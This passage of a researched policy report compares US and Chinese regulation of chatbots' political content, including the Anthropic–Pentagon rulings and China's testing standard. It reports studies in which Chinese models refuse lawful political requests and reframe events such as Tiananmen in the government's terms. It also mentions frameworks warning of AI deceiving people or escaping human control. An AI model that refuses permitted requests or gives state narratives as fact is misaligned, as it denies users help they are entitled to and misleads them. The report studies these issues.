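But the timing also points to other causes. Meta said in April 2025, three months before the order, that leading models had leaned left and that it was trying to remove bias from Llama 4. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less biased than its earlier models, but it released GPT-5 two weeks after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to have shaped much of the training. Both companies may have been responding to the wider political mood, or to customers who dislike being lectured.

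Later results don't suggest that AI companies rushed to please the government either. In the Washington Post's disputed test of June 2026, GPT-5.5's short answers still leaned left. Vendors can also meet M-26-04's minimum requirements without retraining a model. Better evidence of federal influence would be a company's internal messages linking a training decision to a federal contract, or a model whose answers shifted on the topics in the order, such as race and sex, but not on others.

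### Content laws with no ideological test

The firmest American rule on AI-generated content is the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, not political opinion. The act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The FTC enforces that duty.

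The act applies to the people who publish an image and to the sites that host it. Minnesota also regulates the AI tools that make such images. Since 1 August 2026 it has banned AI "nudification", defined as generating a realistic intimate body part that was not in the original picture. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a record of xAI's lawsuit against the state.

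xAI argued that the ban restricted speech because of its content and was too broad. The Justice Department filed in the company's support, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, noting that the state had passed it nearly unanimously to prevent an undisputed harm (Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). The ruling says less about free speech than that suggests. The judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, and xAI has appealed.

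In Minnesota, as in Colorado, the department sided with a company that wanted fewer rules on what its model produces. This position conflicts with the idea that the administration simply wants more control over AI content.

### From binding rule to informal pressure

The table ranks the routes by how binding they are and shows what a company risks by ignoring each one. It includes the neutrality order for comparison.

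| Route | What a company risks by ignoring it | Does it test political content? |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | FTC penalties for platforms; prosecution for people who publish the images | No |
| Neutrality order and contract terms | Loss of a federal contract | Yes, but disclosure can satisfy much of it |
| Federal lawsuits against state laws | Nothing; a win would free companies from state duties | Not directly; the Colorado claim is about equal treatment |
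| FTC's proposed statement | An investigation, and a case that the FTC would have to prove | Yes, unless the company discloses the slant |
| Letters from legislators and attorneys general | A subpoena, a state lawsuit or bad publicity | Often |
| The Center's tests of Chinese models | Bad publicity for the Chinese developer | Yes, for one government's narratives |
| Spillover from federal buying | Nothing directly | Only if developers choose to apply the federal tests to everyone |

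The federal measures that most directly concern political opinion are mostly the weaker ones. The FTC's proposed statement could change that without a new law. If the commission adopted it and won a case against a company for an undisclosed political slant, every developer selling to Americans would have to consider whether it needed to publicly explain its own post-training choices.

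## What limits does the First Amendment set?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting or punishing speech because officials dislike it, but it leaves the government much freer when it buys something. The Army can pay an agency to write recruitment advertisements without also paying for anti-war ones, but it can't fine a newspaper for refusing to print the Army's advertisements. The neutrality rules for federal purchases resemble the Army's order for advertisements, while a neutrality rule for every AI company would be more like the fine.

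### What the government pays for

The administration's best precedent is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). Federal health officials had barred family planning clinics from using a federal grant to advise patients on abortion, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule 5–4. It reasoned that the government may fund one activity without funding the alternative. The clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programmes run with their own money.

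By the same reasoning, an agency that puts a chatbot on its website is choosing what the government tells the public, and the developer can still sell a different version elsewhere. A government may favour a view in its own communications, so the complaint that Trump's order singles out left-leaning ideas is weaker here than it would be against a law regulating the public.

Critics also say that "ideological" is too vague, but *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) weakens that objection. The Supreme Court upheld a law telling officials to consider "decency and respect" when awarding arts grants, and accepted vaguer criteria for a grant than it would for a criminal law. But it warned that the case would be different if officials used such criteria to penalise views they disliked.

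*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) sets a firmer limit. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV abroad on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, and the Court struck down the condition. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it could not make a group profess a belief as its own, because the group could not then drop that belief in its privately funded work.

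The strongest argument against the neutrality rules is that they can affect speech the government didn't buy. If an agency insists on different post-training, the developer may have to change the model the public uses as well. The argument is weak against M-26-04's minimum terms, since a vendor can meet them by supplying documents. It would be much stronger against an agency that refused to accept a separate government version of the model.

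### Punishing a contractor for speaking

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court decided that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for their speech. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county, whose commissioners ended his contract after he had often criticised them. Courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. The Court did not decide whether bidders with no existing contract have the same protection.

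An agency can drop a chatbot for giving slanted answers, but not because the developer's chief executive criticised the president. The rules apply to the product and not the company's opinions, which counts in their favour. But retaliation would be hard to prove. An official who is angry about a speech could record "ideological content" as the reason, and GSA's clause lets the government suspend a model at any time. The vendor would have to show the real motive, probably from emails that it could get only by suing.

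### Threats without a rule

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned government pressure applied through third parties. After a school shooting in Florida, a New York financial regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly offered to treat insurers' unrelated violations leniently if they cut ties with the NRA, a gun rights group. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the group's lawsuit to continue. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten legal penalties to suppress its speech.

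A published contract term is not a threat of that kind, so the neutrality order itself is fairly safe under *Vullo*. Officials could still break the rule by what they say in private. If an official told a vendor it would lose its contracts unless its public chatbot changed its answers on immigration, the official would be using federal purchasing much as Vullo allegedly used insurance law. Letters to AI companies that hint at legal action raise the same problem, although an official can ask a question without making a threat.

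### Editorial choice, and whether AI output is speech

Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large social media platforms remove or demote posts, partly because their politicians thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis without finally deciding whether either law was valid. But the majority wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts is a form of expression, and that a government may not interfere with it to get the ideological balance it prefers.

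That reasoning would be the main obstacle to a neutrality rule for all AI companies. Defenders of the purchasing rules can answer that Florida and Texas were regulating private platforms, not buying a service. The FTC defends its proposal on hidden slant by arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that First Amendment protection might change if a platform left its choices to an AI system, because the link to a human decision would be weaker. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was "not prepared" to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit a mother brought after her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court ruled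 on the question. The September 2026 decision on Minnesota's "nudification" ban didn't resolve it either.

A developer has a better claim to protection for its post-training choices than for any single answer. Deciding how a model should handle contested topics looks like an editor's work, but nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular reply. A developer that calls every answer its own speech will also find it harder to deny responsibility when an answer defames someone. Users may have a separate right to receive information from a model.

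No one appears to have sued over Executive Order 14319 itself. The companies best placed to sue also want federal contracts, and they can satisfy much of the order through disclosure. GSA has also removed the ban on partisan judgments from its clause, which leaves them less to object to. A challenge would be more likely if an agency rejected a named model for its politics.

### What Anthropic refused

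The courts have come closest to these questions in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was about military use of Claude, not the neutrality order. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

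In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the people who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth maintained that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

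On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats fit together badly, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, and three sanctions followed:

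- On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon.
- About an hour later, Hegseth barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

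Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the laws must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation.

### The August ruling

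Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, on these grounds:

1. **Retaliation.** Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the sanctions, and the government failed to show that it would have imposed them anyway. That violated the First Amendment.
2. **Due process.** The government gave Anthropic no notice of its reasons and no chance to answer them before acting, which violated the Fifth Amendment.
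3. **The boycott.** No law allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded this.
4. **The designation.** The law before Lin, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. An open disagreement over contract terms doesn't fit that definition. The Pentagon also skipped required steps, and its reasons appeared to be a pretext.
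5. **The agencies' orders.** The Pentagon and eight other agencies had no legal authority for the orders they issued to cut off Anthropic.

The evidence on motive came largely from the Pentagon's documents. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, wrote the memo that justified the designation. He said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. It is hard to see why he would want a deal with a company he believed might sabotage military software.

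Lin also decided that the balancing test from *Umbehr* did not apply, because a government-wide ban and a boycott go far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under the test anyway. She used *Vullo* to reject the government's argument that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech.

The ruling has limits. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. She also wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

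Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, thought Lin had discounted a practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that commanders face uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells office software to the Army should have to stop using Claude for its own accounts.

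### The Pentagon's win on appeal

Lin's ruling did not cover the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that Michael posted on 3 September that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk". A day earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the company and the government were "in tune together".

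The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that the main issue was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would work as needed.

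On the First Amendment, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his opinion at length. He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and acted only when Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free speech question.

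| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on national security systems | The 2018 supply chain law |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Claude's refusals of government requests | A health agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem | Support for doubting that Claude would work as needed |
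| Notice to Anthropic | Came too late | Prompt and fair |
| Result | Designation, boycott and agency orders unlawful | Designation stands |

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but they give conflicting accounts of the Pentagon's motive. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that advocacy alone didn't provoke the Pentagon. But Amodei's final refusal was both a contract decision and a public criticism, so the timing can't show which of the two the Pentagon was reacting to. The breadth of the sanctions favours Lin's account, because a refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude but not why Hegseth would forbid unrelated business with Anthropic.

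On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The technology trade association CCIA also objects, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply chain risk and that contractors face more uncertainty. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

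### The state's power over a developer's values

Both courts accept that the Pentagon can refuse to buy a model whose built-in limits it dislikes. The D.C. Circuit majority went further, describing Claude's restrictions as including its "constitution", a set of principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow, such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Under that ruling, what a developer teaches a model in post-training can help justify calling it a security risk, even without evidence of sabotage. Since every major developer trains limits into its models, the Pentagon could use the same reasoning against others.

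The court upheld only the Pentagon's power to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Neither court held that the government may order a developer to retrain a model or stop selling it to the public. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to such an order, but he never carried it out, so no judge has ruled on it.

Neither court ruled on the neutrality order. Trump called Anthropic "woke", but the disputed terms were about weapons and surveillance, and M-26-04 exempts national security systems. The rulings could still matter in a later case about political slant. A vendor could rely on Lin's reasoning if officials publicly attacked its politics and then cut it off across the government, but the government could rely on Katsas's if the vendor had refused a written neutrality term.

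## How does China control what AI says?

The Chinese government openly tells every company that offers a chatbot to the public which political content to keep out of the answers, and it requires most of them to pass a safety assessment before launch. The First Amendment makes such rules difficult in the United States. The main Chinese regulation dates from 2023. A technical standard turns it into a test with question banks and pass marks, and companies run much of that test themselves.

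### Whom the Interim Measures bind

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven agencies issued them, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including companies that only sell access to their models through a programming interface.

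Article 4 requires providers to uphold the core socialist values. It bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. The same article includes ordinary consumer protections, requiring providers to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and make answers more accurate.

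The measures make providers responsible as the "producers" of the content, so a company can't escape blame by arguing that no employee wrote a particular reply. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. It must also act against users who use its service to break the law, and report them.

The final text is milder than the April 2023 draft. The Decoder reports that the draft would have required a government safety review of every model, and that the final version calls for companies to take effective measures rather than guarantee results.

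### Filing before release

Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures don't define the phrase, but a general-purpose chatbot open to the public almost certainly qualifies. Providers of such services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC.

Officials call this filing rather than licensing, but in practice it works much like a licence because a company must complete it before launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity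 standards committee TC260, requires a company that builds its service on someone else's model to choose one that the developer has already filed.

Supervision continues after launch. Inspectors can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". According to the CAC's public account, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and two other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

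### What the standard requires

"Core socialist values" is too vague for an engineer to test. TC260's 2024 document spelled out what the phrase means in practice. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

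The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern core socialist values, from inciting subversion to spreading false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement.
- Seven concern individual rights, such as privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

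The checks begin with the training data. A developer samples each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and rejects it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", mainly meaning content with any of the first 29 risks. The developer then filters the sources it keeps. Later checks cover the finished model.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
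| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of banned content |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of banned content |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

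The developer has to update the question banks at least once a month. The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the groups on core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each risk in the other groups.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, and a public service adds filters on top, so the mark is less lenient than it looks. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and for staff to monitor the service. A provider must also warn users that if they keep entering banned content, it will take action, such as suspending their access.

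The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not compulsory. But its stated purpose is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting a public chatbot approved. In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### One question through the test

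Suppose a developer wants to test the question "What happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" The truthful answer is that soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square.

The standard supplies no questions, so the developer has to decide whether this one belongs in the bank of questions to answer or the bank of questions to refuse. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. The bank of questions to answer has to cover China's history and political system. A plain question about a date isn't extreme, so on a literal reading it belongs in that bank, but a cautious developer would probably put it in the bank of questions to refuse.

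The question could also go into the main bank, under harm to the national image or to social stability. The three likeliest responses then fare differently:

- The model describes the killings. A grader would probably find a political risk and fail the answer.
- The model declines to answer. The reply contains nothing banned, so it passes here, but it counts against the model if the question is also in the bank of questions to answer.
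- The model gives the Party's account, in which the government restored order. This passes in both banks, and fails only if the developer has listed the question as one to refuse.

A model can still pass if it fails up to 100 of the 1,000 main questions and refuses up to 15 of the 300 it should answer. But a developer facing hundreds of questions about Chinese politics can't have its model refuse them all, so the limit on refusals gives it a reason to teach the model the official answers instead.

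If a member of the public typed the same question into the finished chatbot, the keyword filter might block it before it reached the model.

### Labels, penalties and exemptions

The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, apply to AI content regardless of its political content. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear and record in the file's metadata that AI made it. Online platforms check the metadata and warn users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. The rules are aimed more at deception than at political dissent, but metadata that names the service also helps officials trace a post to its source.

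Regulators punish breaches of the Interim Measures first under older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a breach, regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The Decoder notes that the final text dropped the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 allow larger fines, of up to 10 million yuan, for the gravest failures to deal with banned content. A long suspension would probably cost a large developer more than that. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

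The measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can give its staff an unfiled model, and a laboratory can train one that would fail every political question. A developer that publishes model weights for people abroad to download doesn't appear to be serving the mainland public either, so the measures give it no obvious reason to build political limits into those weights. Researchers have nevertheless found such limits there.

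### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating most of them in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%.

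Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. The Chinese models Baichuan and ChatGLM were about as accurate as the American models.

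The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology or different customers can't fully explain it. ChatGLM refused least often of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but a single model with academic origins is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved the cause.

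A later study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested how the setting of a request affects whether Chinese models refuse it. The researchers wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, planned a petition for a Canadian city but steered the user towards official channels when the cities were Chinese.

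The models were also warier of organising than of opinion, even when the opinion favoured the government:

| Request | Expressing a view | Mobilising other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 24% refused | 54% refused |
| Opposes the government | 42% refused | 66% refused |

Earlier research found a similar priority on Chinese social media, where censors left up a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people. One explanation is that criticism tells rulers where officials are failing, while organised crowds threaten them. The chatbots are less selective than the censors were, refusing 42% of requests for plain criticism. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to classify the requests, three could tell criticism from mobilisation about 95% of the time, so mistaking criticism for a call to protest doesn't explain the refusals. Developers have good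 reason to be overcautious if they risk punishment for letting too much through but not for blocking too much.

These results don't show that Chinese models are more restrictive on every political subject. In a separate test of harmful requests, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that Chinese models singled out political requests more than American models did. American models also refused 23% of the lawful requests set in China and none of those set in other countries, so some of the caution about China isn't unique to Chinese developers.

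### From refusal to the official account

A model can give the government's version of events instead of refusing to answer, and a count of refusals would miss this. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. The researchers showed the models politically sensitive pictures, asked about some of the same subjects in text, and collected 21,708 responses. Two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then judged whether each response advanced the Chinese government's narrative.

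Some responses called a column of tanks in central Beijing a "military parade" and a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. By Claude's count, the Chinese models gave such answers 12.9% of the time and the others 4.0%. Every model gave them more often when asked in Chinese.

Across four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen, the share of state-aligned answers rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, with a low of 2.0% in the third generation. These changes are consistent with developers responding to a test that penalises both banned content and too many refusals. They don't prove that the standard caused the change, because the later models also differ in size and design.

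The exact rates are uncertain too. Human experts often disagreed about which answers favoured the government, and both AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified. The rates for Chinese models were 1.6 to 3.2 times those for other models, depending on the judge, but the difference wasn't statistically significant across so few models. If the trend in Qwen is real, though, it matters because users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but may have no reason to doubt a confident answer.

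### What stays in a downloaded model

Some of the censorship happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's own service on 646 sensitive topics, and for some requests the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its Kimi K3 model could reply. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own computers avoids such filters.

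The filters can also block harmless questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals were rare, occurring in 18 of 23,736 attempts with Chinese models. The study also warns that a model may refuse a question on its developer's service but answer it on another company's, so test results depend on the service used as well as the model.

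Other limits are built into the models' weights. Yang and colleagues tested downloadable versions of the models, so the official framing came from the models and not from a Chinese company's filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 appears in several languages and passes to smaller models that developers train on R1's answers. An American start-up's product could therefore inherit the censorship without using a DeepSeek model directly.

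But a Chinese model isn't necessarily heavily censored. *R1dacted* (2025) tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on all 10,030 prompts from its study of R1. The model clearly refused only 13, most of them about Tiananmen. That count covers only refusals, so QwQ may have answered other prompts with the official line. Censorship also depends on the language of the question, as the US government found when it tested an earlier Kimi model.

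Chinese information control can also affect models built by non-Chinese companies. The Chinese government fills the Chinese-language internet with its own account of events and removes others, which influences any model trained on that text. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open dataset used to train language models. Neither that study nor the related research Fortune cites shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

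### Severe risks under the same system

The bodies that police AI's political answers also work on the risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control. In its 2024 requirements, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. This instruction was general and came with no test. These dangers are not named among the 31 risks in the 2025 standard.

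TC260 covers them in a separate series of annual frameworks, which it writes under the CAC's guidance. AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and could escape human control. It also set out principles for trustworthy AI.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) a year later, on 14 September, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface describes AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and warns of automated cyberattacks and of digital risks spreading into the physical world. It also describes models that have begun to improve themselves, and calls for vigilance over whether the technology will advance beyond what humans can predict and control. A new appendix covers managing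 the risks of AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers' warnings about such risks drew attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of them.

The frameworks are weaker than the rules on content. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that Framework 3.0 is guidance, not binding law, but that regulators can use it to judge companies. Under the content rules, a developer must show that its chatbot handles political questions acceptably before releasing it to the public. The standard for that assessment has no pass mark for how well the model can hack or whether it evades its operators' control.

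On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These measures could close the gap if the standards include tests that a developer can fail.

Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the essay's most serious scenario, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI develops goals that conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative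 Chinese outlet.

The essay is a sign of what senior Party thinkers now consider respectable to discuss, but it isn't a policy and doesn't call for slower development. According to the post, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view. Chinese companies are meanwhile pursuing some of what the essay warns about. Zhipu, one of the country's leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the same post.

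### The official case for one system

Chinese officials present political control as part of AI safety. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a single policy can use it to cover subversive essays, leaked personal data and runaway agents. The stated aims of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. The measures commit the state to giving development and security equal weight. Framework 3.0 leans further towards development, making innovation the first priority and preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance.

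The argument for these controls is roughly that a chatbot produces information for a very large audience, so its provider should answer for it as other producers do. On this view, false or inflammatory content can damage social stability and national unity, on which everyone's welfare depends. Because a popular service can move public opinion quickly, officials should check it before it launches instead of waiting for harm. Wen adds that innovation without safety is more destructive, and so isn't truly effective innovation.

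Much of this control is reasonable when it applies to fraud, defamation or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Having one regulator that already inspects training data and can order a company to correct its model is also a practical advantage. If Beijing wanted to require tests for dangerous capabilities, it could add them to a filing process that hundreds of services have already been through.

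The argument is much weaker for political content, because the Party decides what counts as harm and benefits most from the rule. Liu and colleagues found that models refused more than half of the lawful, peaceful requests to mobilise people in support of the government, which is hard to explain as protection of the public. The rules also undermine their own requirement, in the Interim Measures, that providers make answers more accurate and reliable. A model that gives a truthful account of June 1989 is likely to fail the test, while one that repeats the Party's account can pass.

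## Are the American and Chinese approaches now alike?

The US and Chinese governments can now both ask a developer how its chatbot handles political questions, and both leave most of the testing to the developer. But the American rules cover models the government buys and call for neutral answers, while the Chinese rules cover every public chatbot and require it to support the Party's position on some questions.

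### The content rules side by side

| | US rules for federal purchases | Chinese rules for public services |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sell LLMs to federal agencies | Anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Main demand | Truthful answers and no hidden, intentional partisan judgments | Uphold core socialist values; no content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity |
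| Who tests | Mostly the vendor; agencies may run their own tests | Mostly the company, against a national standard; regulators can inspect |
| When | Before purchase and during the contract | Before launch and for as long as the service runs |
| Can disclosure replace a change to the answers? | Often, under the neutrality principle | No |
| Penalty | Loss of the contract, and in some cases damages for false claims | Orders to correct the model, suspension, and fines in serious cases |
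| What a court can undo | Punishment for a company's speech and, in principle, the rule itself | A particular penalty, but not the rule on free speech grounds |
| Private use | Not covered | Exempt if the company doesn't offer the model to the public |

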